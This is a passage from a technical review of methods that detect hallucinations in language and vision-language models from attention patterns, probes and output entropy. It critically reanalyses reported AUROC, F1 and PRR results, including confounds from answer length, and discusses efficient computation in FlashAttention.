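If lost or scattered attention causes hallucinations, correcting it should reduce them. Li and colleagues steer heads towards patches that several heads attend to, and carry over attention from earlier steps. Song and colleagues raise the scores of image patches before softmax, most strongly in heads with high object entropy and for patches that score highly across heads. Both papers report fewer hallucinations without retraining, and Song and colleagues also report success in guiding a four-legged robot.

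Neither intervention isolates the effect of spread. The adjustment by Song and colleagues never lowers a patch's score, so it also increases total attention to the image. For example, adding 0.8 to every patch's score would raise the image's share of attention from 0.10 to about 0.20 without changing the spread. A cleaner experiment would sharpen attention within the image while holding the image's total share constant.

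Zohrabi and colleagues compared several interventions, including PAI, which amplifies attention to the image. They ran PAI themselves on 500 photographs. The figures are the percentage of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object when the models always chose the most probable token.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.6 | 53.0 | 30.6 |
| PAI (more attention to the image) | 34.5 | 49.9 | 29.3 |
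| Detecting and deleting hallucinated objects | 17.6 | 15.6 | 11.8 |

Amplifying attention to the image cut hallucinations by a third in LLaVA-1.5, which is reasonable evidence that the amount of attention matters in that model. In the other two models, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Deleting suspect objects from the finished descriptions worked better in all three. The researchers used their own detector to mark the objects and GPT-5 to edit the text. Changing attention inside a model also often made its descriptions repetitive or unnatural.

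### Applying the method to text

Tasks based on a document resemble image description because the input stays fixed while the output grows. When a model summarises an 8,000-token report, a researcher can rescale the attention over the report's tokens to sum to 1 and compute its entropy, which has a maximum of 8.99 nats throughout the summary. The total attention to the report is a separate measure, closely related to the lookback ratio, which compares attention to the supplied text with attention to the generated text. Documents vary in length, unlike images with a fixed number of patches, so the fairest comparison is between supported and unsupported claims at similar positions in summaries of the same document. The presence of a supplied passage may also help explain why attention entropy did so well on HaluEval-QA, although answer length and punctuation are other possible explanations.

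There is no equivalent measurement when a model answers from memory, because the only fixed text is the prompt, which does not contain the evidence. Attention entropy over the prompt's few words could still differ between right and wrong answers, but it could not show whether the model had found the information needed to answer.

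## Statistics of where attention goes

Several detectors use statistics that, unlike attention entropy, depend on which tokens receive the attention. Suppose a model is summarising a document, and one head attends to four document tokens and two tokens the model has already written. If the document tokens get weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and the model's own two tokens get 0.1 each, the entropy is 1.61 nats. Swapping the weights of 0.4 and 0.2 with those on the model's own tokens does not change the entropy, but it reduces the document's share of the attention from 0.8 to 0.4.

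### Attention to the document and to the output

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed the best known of these statistics. For each head and each generated token, they compute

lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

where C is the average attention weight per token of the supplied text and G is the average weight per token of the text generated so far. In the example above, the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.25.

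Because C and G are averages per token, a head that attends evenly to everything has a ratio of 0.5 at any length. With an attention sink in the prompt, the ratio rises as the output grows. If a head always gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token of a 100-token prompt and spreads the rest evenly, its ratio is 0.80 after 100 generated tokens and 0.94 after 900. The head appears to look back more, although its behaviour has not changed. At the first generated token, there is no earlier output to attend to, so *LEMON* (2026), which describes the same features, sets G to zero and the ratio starts at 1.

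Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the passages that the documents did not support, and people agreed with it on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries. The researchers averaged each head's ratio over a passage and trained a logistic regression on the 1,024 averages. They compared this detector with a hidden-state probe on the marked passages and on eight-token windows, which do not require knowing in advance where an unsupported passage begins. The table gives the AUROCs.

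| Detector and training task | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Hidden states, questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Lookback ratios, summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

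In the windows test, the lookback ratios transferred better than the hidden states, but 0.66 is a weak result, and this test is the closest to monitoring a model on a new task.

In the classifier, less attention to the document predicted hallucination for some heads and a truthful passage for others. When the classifier moved from questions to summaries, the ten heads with the most positive weights gave an AUROC of 0.651, the ten with the most negative weights gave 0.595, the ten with the largest weights of either sign gave 0.712, and all the heads together gave 0.853. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads keep the output faithful to the document while others keep it consistent with itself. A head's sign in a regression with 1,024 correlated inputs is not very reliable evidence of what the head does, but the mix of signs does show that averaging the ratio across heads would lose information.

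They also used the detector to choose among eight candidate continuations, eight tokens at a time. This raised the share of accurate summaries on another news dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%, while choosing with the hidden-state probes barely changed it.

Later comparisons have been less favourable. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (also titled *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*), Ogasa and Arase (2025) tried to label every token of model-written answers, summaries and business descriptions as supported or not. With Llama 3 8B processing the texts, the lookback classifier reached F1 scores (out of 100) of 20.5 for answers, 0.6 for descriptions and 0.0 for summaries. But only 3% to 5% of the tokens were hallucinated, and they found that the classifier almost always predicted "no hallucination". Such a classifier can still rank tokens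 well, so a lower threshold might have given a much better F1. The result shows that the method is hard to use when errors are rare, but the ratios may still contain information.

A second comparison, in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, scored detectors by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much average answer quality improves when the most suspect answers are discarded, up to half of the set. Random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1. Over ten datasets, Lookback Lens averaged 0.495 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but 0.166 when trained on the other nine. On German–English translation it fell from 0.613 to −0.018. Chuang and colleagues had tested transfer between two tasks that both supply a document, whereas these ten datasets included translation, multiple choice and questions answered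 from memory. The way a head divides its attention between prompt and output probably means something different in each kind of task.

### Attention to the preceding token

The researchers who made this comparison developed RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), a detector based on the finding that certain heads attend less to the preceding token in incorrect answers. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer except at "falcon", where its attention to that token dropped sharply.

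RAUQ needs no labelled answers. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, it selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the answer.
2. It sets the confidence of the first token, c₁, to that token's probability, p₁.
3. For each later token, it computes cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is the token's probability, aᵢ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token, and α is a constant.
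4. It averages −ln cᵢ over the answer to get a score for the layer.
5. It takes the highest score among the middle third of the layers.

The researchers set α to 0.2 for base models. For instruction-tuned models, they set it to 0.9 and replaced the token's probability with a measure based on output entropy.

Suppose the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The table uses α = 0.2 and compares a head whose attention to the preceding token stays at 0.7 with one whose attention drops to 0.2 at the third token.

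| Token | Probability | Steady attention | Confidence | Attention with a drop | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Layer score | | | 0.41 | | 0.67 |

For the third token with steady attention, the sum is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.664 = 0.49. The drop raises the suspicion score by more than half, although the probabilities are identical.

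Entropy could fail to show the same event. If the rest of the head's attention goes to a sink, the sink's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while the other weight falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and the head's entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.50 nats.

The researchers tested RAUQ on twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations. The table compares the average PRR of RAUQ, semantic entropy and perplexity, which is based on token probabilities.

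| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Falcon 3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.413 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.351 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.257 | 0.268 |

RAUQ had the best average for all four models, but its lead over perplexity was modest. Its average AUROC was 0.716, compared with 0.710 for perplexity. Attention to the preceding token is a weak signal without token probabilities. A score that used only these attention weights, from the selected heads, had an average PRR of 0.144 with Llama.

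Some of RAUQ's advantage may come from answer length. If a model assigns every token a probability of 1 and attention to the preceding token stays at 0.7, perplexity is the same for answers of any length. RAUQ's confidence, however, starts at 1 and decays towards 0.45, because each step multiplies the previous confidence by a number below 1. Its uncertainty score is therefore 0 for a one-token answer, 0.58 for a ten-token answer and almost 0.79 for a very long one. Since wrong answers tend to be longer, this decay could help detect them even if attention were unrelated to errors.

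The published ablation does not rule this out. Removing attention from the recursion lowered the average PRR for Llama from 0.413 to 0.330, but this amounts to setting aᵢ to 1, which also removes the decay, so the drop can't be attributed to attention alone. A fairer control would replace attention with a constant such as 0.7. The researchers also tried replacing the attention weights with importance scores computed from gradients, and the average over seven datasets barely changed (0.444 to 0.440). They take this as a sign that the method is flexible, but it also suggests that RAUQ depends little on what is specific to attention.

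When RAUQ gave a low suspicion score to a wrong answer in TruthfulQA, the error was usually a common misconception, which a model may repeat without any sign of uncertainty.

### Divergence from even attention

Van Dijk measures each head's divergence from uniform attention (ln n − H), which depends on how widely attention is spread, not on where it falls. Van Dijk then averages this divergence over each answer and trains a logistic regression on the averages to predict whether the answer is correct. The training method sets most heads' regression weights to zero.

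The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA (trivia questions answered from memory), 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA (questions with supplied passages), and 0.77 to 0.95 on grade-school mathematics, depending on the model. It was about 0.90 on TruthfulQA, where the models only had to choose the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Van Dijk trained and tested each probe on the same dataset and left transfer between datasets to future work. Transfer may well be poor, because the probe selected largely different heads for each dataset.

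Van Dijk also tested answer length alone on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B and reports an AUROC of 0.36, treating it as close to chance or a weak reverse relationship. The scoring counted longer answers as more likely to be correct, so flipping the sign gives 0.64, which makes length a useful detector. The probe did much better, so it cannot be measuring length alone. Length still enters its features, because every head's divergence at a given token contains the same ln n term, which stays in any weighted sum unless the weights sum to zero. Adding length to the probe as a separate input would show how much the divergences contribute.

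The direction of the effect is unclear. Van Dijk writes that divergence tends to be higher in wrong answers, especially at the extremes, which would mean that wrong answers have more concentrated attention, contrary to premise 3. But elsewhere in the paper, Van Dijk attributes the signal to "consistent attention diffusion", because using each head's maximum divergence instead of its average lowered the AUROC to 0.795. Answer length could explain the extremes, since wrong answers were longer in this dataset and, with a fixed sink, divergence from uniform rises as the text grows.

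Little evidence supports the claim that the signal is concentrated on names and numbers. Van Dijk found that 73% of the words in the top 1% by divergence were named entities, but so were 67% of all the words. The sample had 1,445 words, so the top 1% is about 15 words, 11 of which were named entities.

Divergence measured over the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, gave an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 over the answer. Much of the signal therefore reflects the question. Attention may differ between easier and harder questions for reasons unrelated to any particular false word.

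### Attention as a graph

Two more methods treat tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the links between them. Both reduce to fairly simple quantities.

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, use the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Laplacian. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so this matrix has zeros above its diagonal, and its eigenvalues are just the diagonal entries. The entry for token i is

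λᵢ = (average attention that token i receives from itself and later tokens) − (attention that token i gives itself)

Suppose the second of three tokens attends to itself with weight 0.2 and receives weight 0.3 from the third. Its value is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 − 0.2 = 0.05. A token has a high value when later tokens attend to it strongly but it attends little to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value can never exceed zero. Taking the largest values therefore tends to leave out the first token, which is the usual attention sink.

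The method sorts the received-attention values for each head, keeps the largest 5 to 100, and feeds them to a logistic regression. Sorting discards which token each value belongs to, so the result describes how received attention is distributed, not whether it went to the right words. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.889 on TriviaQA and 0.827 on NQ-Open. The same procedure applied to the attention that tokens give themselves reached 0.843 and 0.790. The comparison does not include answer length, which matters because the largest of many values tends to be higher than the largest of a few, even though each value is an average.

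In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) measure how closely an answer is tied to its prompt. They define the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them, and set the distances among prompt tokens to zero. They find the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. The score is the total length of those links divided by the number of answer tokens.

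For example, suppose the first answer token's highest attention to any prompt token is 0.7, and the second answer token's is 0.2, but the second gives 0.5 to the first. The shortest links have lengths 0.3 and 0.5, so the score is 0.8/2 = 0.4. Flat attention gives a high score because every link is long. An invented phrase whose words attend strongly to one another needs only one long link to the prompt, so it may not raise the score much. Strong attention to a sink in the prompt also counts as a short link, even though it carries little information.

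The researchers use about 100 labelled answers to choose up to ten heads whose scores are higher for hallucinations. The table compares the resulting AUROC with that of maximum output entropy.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B, topological | Mistral 7B, output entropy | Llama 2 7B, topological | Llama 2 7B, output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (answers from a passage) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
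| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| CNN/DM and recent news (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The score worked very well for questions about a passage but offered little or no advantage in most tests on longer output. This may be because averaging over a long answer hides a few unsupported words.

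On HotpotQA with Mistral 7B, van Dijk reports 0.78 for attention divergence and 0.71 for topological divergence. This gap does not establish that spread is the better signal. Van Dijk took the second figure from Bazarova and colleagues, so the labels and prompts may differ, and the comparison uses a probe trained on much more labelled data.

### Errors against the input and errors of knowledge

*The Map of Misbelief* compares detectors on two kinds of error in six instruction-tuned models. To test for errors of knowledge, the researchers asked questions about facts from Wikipedia and about things that do not exist. To test for departures from the input, they used passages that lack the answer, contradict common knowledge or contradict themselves.

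Semantic entropy was best at detecting knowledge errors, which tend to vary from one sample to the next. For errors that conflict with the input, the best methods were versions of RAUQ that replaced attention to the preceding token with average attention to the input or to all earlier tokens. With Qwen2.5 7B on self-contradictory passages, these versions reached an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.709 for the original RAUQ, 0.504 for perplexity and 0.469 for semantic entropy. A misleading passage seems to produce the same wrong answer on every run, so comparing samples does not reveal the error.

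The researchers conclude that attention is well suited to errors against the input. The arithmetic of their method points to a different explanation. Attention weights sum to 1, so the average weight over n earlier tokens cannot exceed 1/n, whatever the model attends to. With a 500-token passage that is 0.002, which makes the attention term in RAUQ's recursion negligible. Every token after the first then has a confidence of about α times its probability. If the first token keeps its full probability, as in the original RAUQ, the score for an answer of N tokens becomes

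score ≈ (average of −ln p) + (1 − 1/N) × ln(1/α)

The first part is the logarithm of perplexity, and the second depends only on the length of the answer. With α = 0.2, the second part is 0 for a one-token answer, 0.80 for two tokens and 1.45 for ten. Since perplexity alone was no better than guessing, almost all of the improvement to 0.722 apparently comes from answer length. Consistent with this, the version using attention to the input and the version using attention to all earlier tokens gave AUROCs that matched to four decimal places. The researchers attribute the match to very small attention values. They also chose α to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks.

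Other results support the same division better. On TriviaQA, which tests knowledge, a method that measures agreement among sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B had a PRR of 0.583, compared with 0.522 for RAUQ. On news summaries, where errors are judged against a source document, the sampling method scored 0.173 and RAUQ scored 0.452. But perplexity scored 0.431 on the summaries, so most of RAUQ's score there probably comes from output probabilities. The strongest evidence that attention helps detect errors against the input comes from SQuAD, where the topological score reached 0.96 and semantic entropy from five samples reached 0.70.

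Detection also varies with how an output departs from its input. Ogasa and Arase trained a detector to find hallucinated tokens from the attention between the tokens of an output. In answers to questions, it found 74% of the tokens that clearly added unsupported information but only 4% of those that clearly contradicted the source. In descriptions of businesses written from structured data, it found 51% of such additions and 65% of such contradictions. A detector's overall score on one task is therefore a poor guide to which errors it will catch on another.

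### Five kinds of faulty answer

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) varied the kind of error while keeping the wording almost fixed. They gave Llama 3.1 8B answers of the form "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", for questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. They then changed the number, inserted a word such as "maybe", swapped in a different question, cut the answer short, or repeated it several times with conflicting numbers.

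One of the statistics tested is the attention score, the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself. Earlier work had associated high values with hallucination. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault, from the best-performing of the 32 layers.

| Fault | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
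| Hedging | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Answer to another question | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Answer cut short | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Repeated, conflicting answers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The attention score was very good at spotting answers to the wrong question, but it ranked repeated, conflicting answers as safer than correct ones. Both results may occur because the score mainly detects whether the text has appeared before. A correct answer in this design repeats the question word for word, so its tokens can attend to the earlier copy instead of themselves. An answer to another question has no copy in the prompt. An answer repeated several times has many copies, so self-attention would fall even though the text contradicts itself.

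The score was much weaker for wrong numbers, the errors closest to factual hallucination. Its performance fell to 0.60 when the three subjects were mixed, because the score's typical value differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. A chatbot that handles every subject would have the same problem. Results also vary by model. Jalilifard and colleagues found more self-attention in the hallucinated answers of two models and less in those of two others.

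Yeats and colleagues largely removed the difference between subjects by comparing each answer with six altered versions, made by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 5. For the smallest errors across all three subjects, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.89. But the wrong answers came from the researchers, and an error that the model generated might look better than its altered versions.

### Whether spread adds to location

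Ogasa and Arase provide the most direct comparison, training their detector first on the average attention each token receives and then adding two entropies, which measure how evenly a token receives attention and how evenly it gives it. With Llama 3 8B and ordinary attention weights, F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.3 for business descriptions and from 40.5 to 42.7 for summaries. They also report a rise from 54.6 to 56.3 for answers to questions, but their precision and recall for the detector without entropies imply an F1 of about 50.4, not 54.6. With weights adjusted for vector length, F1 rose by 1.2 points for descriptions, 3.6 for summaries and 9.7 for answers.

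These gains are mostly small, and they may not come from how spread out attention is. The experiment adds both entropies at once. The entropy of the attention a token gives covers only attention to the output, and the formula does not rescale those weights to sum to 1. This entropy therefore changes when attention moves between the source document and the output, even if the spread within the output stays the same. Part of the apparent benefit of entropy could come from information about where attention goes.

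The distinction is also less sharp when a detector keeps every head separate. Many heads usually attend to one target, such as the preceding token or the sink. If a head normally gives nearly all its attention to the preceding token, a rise in its entropy means some attention has gone elsewhere. A trained classifier can therefore recover some information about location from the entropies of individual heads. This may be why van Dijk's divergences (0.835) and the Laplacian values of Binkowski and colleagues (0.836) scored almost the same on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, although the two studies labelled answers differently. A hidden-state probe reached 0.850.

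An average over all heads loses that information. To catch errors against a document, a detector limited to one number would do better to use a measure of where attention goes, such as the topological score from a few selected heads. For errors of knowledge, there is no document to attend to, and the evidence is stronger for using agreement between repeated answers. No experiment described here adds per-head entropy to a location measure while holding answer length fixed, so none shows that the spread of attention contributes information of its own.

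## What a usable warning signal would need

Attention entropy is worth monitoring only if it catches false claims missed by other available signals, such as answer length, output entropy and hidden-state probes. The probes are the hardest to outperform, and researchers have tested them on long answers, where the attention-collapse hypothesis makes its main prediction.

### Probes on long answers

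*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to detect invented entities (names, dates, citations and similar details) as a model writes them. Five open-weight models answered prompts that call for many specific facts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity as supported or not. The simplest probe is a linear classifier that uses the hidden state at one layer, about 95% of the way up the model, to score every token. A stronger version also trains small LoRA adapters inside the model's layers. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

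The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on general factual prompts (LongFact), medical prompts that the probes were not trained on (HealthBench) and short trivia answers. Recall is the share of invented entities caught when 10% of supported entities trigger a false alarm.

| Detector | LongFact, AUROC | LongFact, recall | HealthBench, AUROC | HealthBench, recall | TriviaQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
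| Output entropy | 0.712 | 30% | 0.647 | 24% | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 39% | 0.604 | 26% | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 65% | 0.873 | 65% | 0.948 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 72% | 0.906 | 71% | 0.983 |

Output entropy worked fairly well on short answers but poorly on long ones, so it is a weak baseline for long answers. The probes are a much stronger one. They run while the model writes and add almost no computation, so attention entropy has no computational advantage over them. Unlike the probes, a single entropy score needs no labelled training data, but the best attention-based detectors do.

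Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, no matter how many short answers they were trained on. They did not test attention entropy, but most results for attention entropy also come from short answers, so those results may be weak evidence of how it performs on long ones.

The labels are noisy. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia text, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Suppose the same rates applied to the models' answers and a fifth of the entities were really invented. Only 56% of the entities labelled as invented would actually be invented, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.75 against these labels. The probes scored higher than that, so either the labels are more accurate on real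 answers or the probes have partly learned which true details the labelling system tends to flag wrongly. An untrained signal such as attention entropy could not learn this, so a fair comparison would need a test set that people had checked.

The researchers also used the probes to make models decline to answer when any token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of questions without the probe and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and right answers from about 212 to 96. The researchers consider this loss of right answers too large for practical use.

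### False alarms when most claims are true

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if few claims are false. Suppose that 5% of claims are false, and that the scores of true and false claims follow normal distributions with the same variance. If the threshold flags 5% of true claims, the share of false claims caught is

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false.

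| AUROC | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 7 (14%) | 48 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 12 (24%) | 48 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 28 (57%) | 48 | 63% |
| 0.94 | 36 (71%) | 48 | 57% |

The first row is close to what More and Pawar's attention features achieved on competition mathematics. The formula is reasonably realistic. It predicts a recall of 68.5% at a 10% false-alarm rate for the adapter probe on Llama 3.1 8B, which had an AUROC of 0.894 on LongFact, and Obeso and colleagues measured 68.0%.

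A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more false claims. If the threshold were set so that half of the alarms were correct, the detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch about 65% of false claims, and the detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch only about 1%.

Weak detectors are more useful where errors are common. In the Mistral 7B biographies that Shelmanov and colleagues labelled, 29% of the claims were unsupported. At that rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch only a quarter of the unsupported claims, but two thirds of its alarms would be correct.

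Long answers also give a detector more chances to be wrong. If each true claim has an independent 5% chance of triggering an alarm, an answer consisting of 40 true claims has an 87% chance of triggering at least one. A warning attached to the whole answer would then be nearly useless, so the signal has to identify the suspect claim.

### A score from output probabilities

The Calibrated Entropy Score uses only the model's output probabilities, which some closed models provide. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, start by collecting the output entropy of every token in a set of correct answers. Let F(x) be the share of those tokens with entropy at or below x. The score for a new answer is

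score = √[F(mean output entropy) × F(maximum output entropy)]

For example, if 70% of the reference tokens have entropy below the answer's mean and 96% have entropy below its maximum, the score is √(0.70 × 0.96) = 0.82. An unsupervised version builds F from all answers, right and wrong, and does about as well.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight short-answer datasets. The unsupervised score's AUROC, averaged over the eight datasets, was 0.665 for Llama 3 8B and 0.678 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.660 and 0.674 for mean output entropy. The score beat answer length in 85% of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, and its AUROC was 0.085 higher overall. The researchers used the same answers to build F and to compute the AUROCs. This probably matters little for the unsupervised version, which uses no labels. However, they also compared 44 formulas on these experiments, and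 the chosen formula's lead over mean entropy is small enough that selecting it from the 44 could explain the lead.

The score comes with mathematical guarantees, which other simple detectors lack. One of them limits false alarms. If the threshold on mean entropy is g nats above the average for correct answers, the chance that a correct answer of m tokens triggers an alarm is at most

exp[−2mg² / (ln d)²]

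where d is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The limit is loose for short answers. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a gap of 0.5 nats, it is 63% for a 128-token answer, and it doesn't reach 5% until the answer has about 830 tokens. Computing entropy over only the 20 most probable tokens would cut that to 54 tokens. However, the gap between right and wrong answers is usually small. In the median experiment, mean token entropy differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

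The guarantees also assume that token entropies are independent draws, all from one distribution in a correct answer and all from another in a hallucinated one. A long answer with one invented name doesn't fit this assumption well, because nearly all its tokens are normal. The maximum also becomes less informative as answers get longer. If a correct answer's m token entropies are independent draws from the reference distribution, F(maximum) averages m / (m + 1), which is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.998 for 500, so the score tends to rise with length even when the answer is correct. Scoring each claim separately might help, but Villani and colleagues leave long answers to future work.

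### What attention adds to other signals

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on premise 4, that the link between attention and errors carries information that length and output entropy do not. Small Qwen3 models each processed a document, a question and an answer that another model had written. A classifier then judged whether the document supported the answer, using the Qwen3 model's output probabilities, its hidden states, or statistics of its attention.

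The researchers tried two sets of attention statistics. The first has seven features, selected from 22 candidates that included attention entropy, the largest attention weight and the lookback ratio. The second summarises how much attention the strongest sinks receive in each head. The table gives F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter reader on three benchmarks.

| Classifier inputs | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
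|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.467 | 0.642 | 0.518 |
| Output probabilities and seven attention features | 0.541 | 0.656 | 0.543 |
| Hidden states | 0.566 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| Hidden states and seven attention features | 0.547 | 0.744 | 0.639 |
| Hidden states and sink features | 0.566 | 0.776 | 0.674 |

Adding attention features to output probabilities gave a statistically significant gain on RAGTruth QA for all four sizes of reader. Adding them to hidden states helped much less. The seven features significantly improved on hidden states alone for two of the four readers on RAGTruth QA, and the sink features did so for the two largest readers on HaluBench. Attention features never significantly lowered F1.

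This reasonably supports the idea that attention carries extra information about errors against a document. It is weaker support for attention entropy, because the classifier used all seven features together, and the sink features measure where attention goes. None of the classifiers took answer length as an input, though length and wording can matter a great deal in such benchmarks. In the original HaluBench, a classifier given only the words of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.84, so Volodichev and colleagues filtered the data before using it.

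A usable signal also has to keep working when people change how they use the model. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) describes a classifier called HeadEntropy, which uses a variant of attention entropy based on the sum of squared weights, averaged over tokens for each head. The researchers trained it on answers written with almost no randomness and tested it on answers written with ordinary sampling. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the AUROC fell only slightly or rose. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, it fell from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers think this probably happened because the models' own accuracy had dropped below the 25% expected from guessing. That would still be a problem, because a monitor is most needed when the model performs badly.

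### Computing entropy in fast attention code

Most current software never stores the attention weights, because they take up too much memory. For a 4,000-token text, the weights of a single layer with 32 heads occupy about a gigabyte. FlashAttention, the standard fast method, processes the text in blocks and keeps only running totals.

Attention entropy can be one of these totals. If a token's score is s, its weight is p = exp(s) / Σ exp(s), so ln p = s − ln Σ exp(s). Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

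H = ln Σ exp(s) − Σ p s

FlashAttention already keeps a running sum of exp(s). The software only has to keep a second running sum, of s × exp(s), and divide it by the first at the end. The scores for "The Nile rises in" were 0, 2, 1 and 1. Processing the text in two blocks gives the following totals.

| Block | Sum of exp(s) | Sum of s × exp(s) |
|---|---|---|
| "The", "Nile" | 8.39 | 14.78 |
| "rises", "in" | 5.44 | 5.44 |
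| Total | 13.83 | 20.21 |

The entropy is ln 13.83 − 20.21/13.83 = 2.626 − 1.462 = 1.164 nats, which matches the value computed from the full set of weights. Real code also subtracts the highest score so far, to avoid very large numbers. The code can look up the sink's weight separately with little extra computation, and the formula that splits entropy into a sink part and H_rest then gives the entropy of the remaining attention. *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) derives the same formula, and *ToProVAR* (2026) describes a similar running total for an image generator.

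Volodichev and colleagues computed entropy and the statistics behind five published detectors in every head and layer of Qwen3-8B. This slowed the model's processing of a text by 16% at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. On one sample with a 785-token answer, their method used 23 MiB of extra memory, compared with 2.1 GiB for storing the attention weights. Their code processes a finished answer in a single call, so it can't yet give warnings during generation. It also doesn't support sliding-window attention, which some models use.

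Attention entropy is harder to use with closed models, because their providers do not expose attention weights. Users can instead run the finished answer through a small open model, as Volodichev and colleagues did. With a trained classifier, their 4-billion-parameter model had a higher F1 than the best of nine language models prompted as judges on two of the three benchmarks. But the small model's attention entropy does not show whether the closed model's attention flattened while it generated the answer. A small model may also lack the knowledge to check claims that have no supporting document.

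Some models have layers without softmax attention. Linear attention, which Zhang and colleagues mention as an approximation that takes less compute, avoids computing the softmax weights, and Mamba has no attention weights. In a model that mixes such layers with softmax attention layers, attention entropy covers only part of the computation.

### Changing how sharply a model attends

To find out whether flat attention causes errors, researchers have to change the attention. Hu and colleagues sharpened attention in a small model, which restored its ability to find planted facts. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on a full-size model, Llama 3.1 8B. They split a context into pieces, had the model process each piece separately, and then let the question attend to all of them. The more pieces there were, the higher the attention entropy and the worse the results. In language modelling, attention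 entropy correlated at about 0.95 with the logarithm of perplexity.

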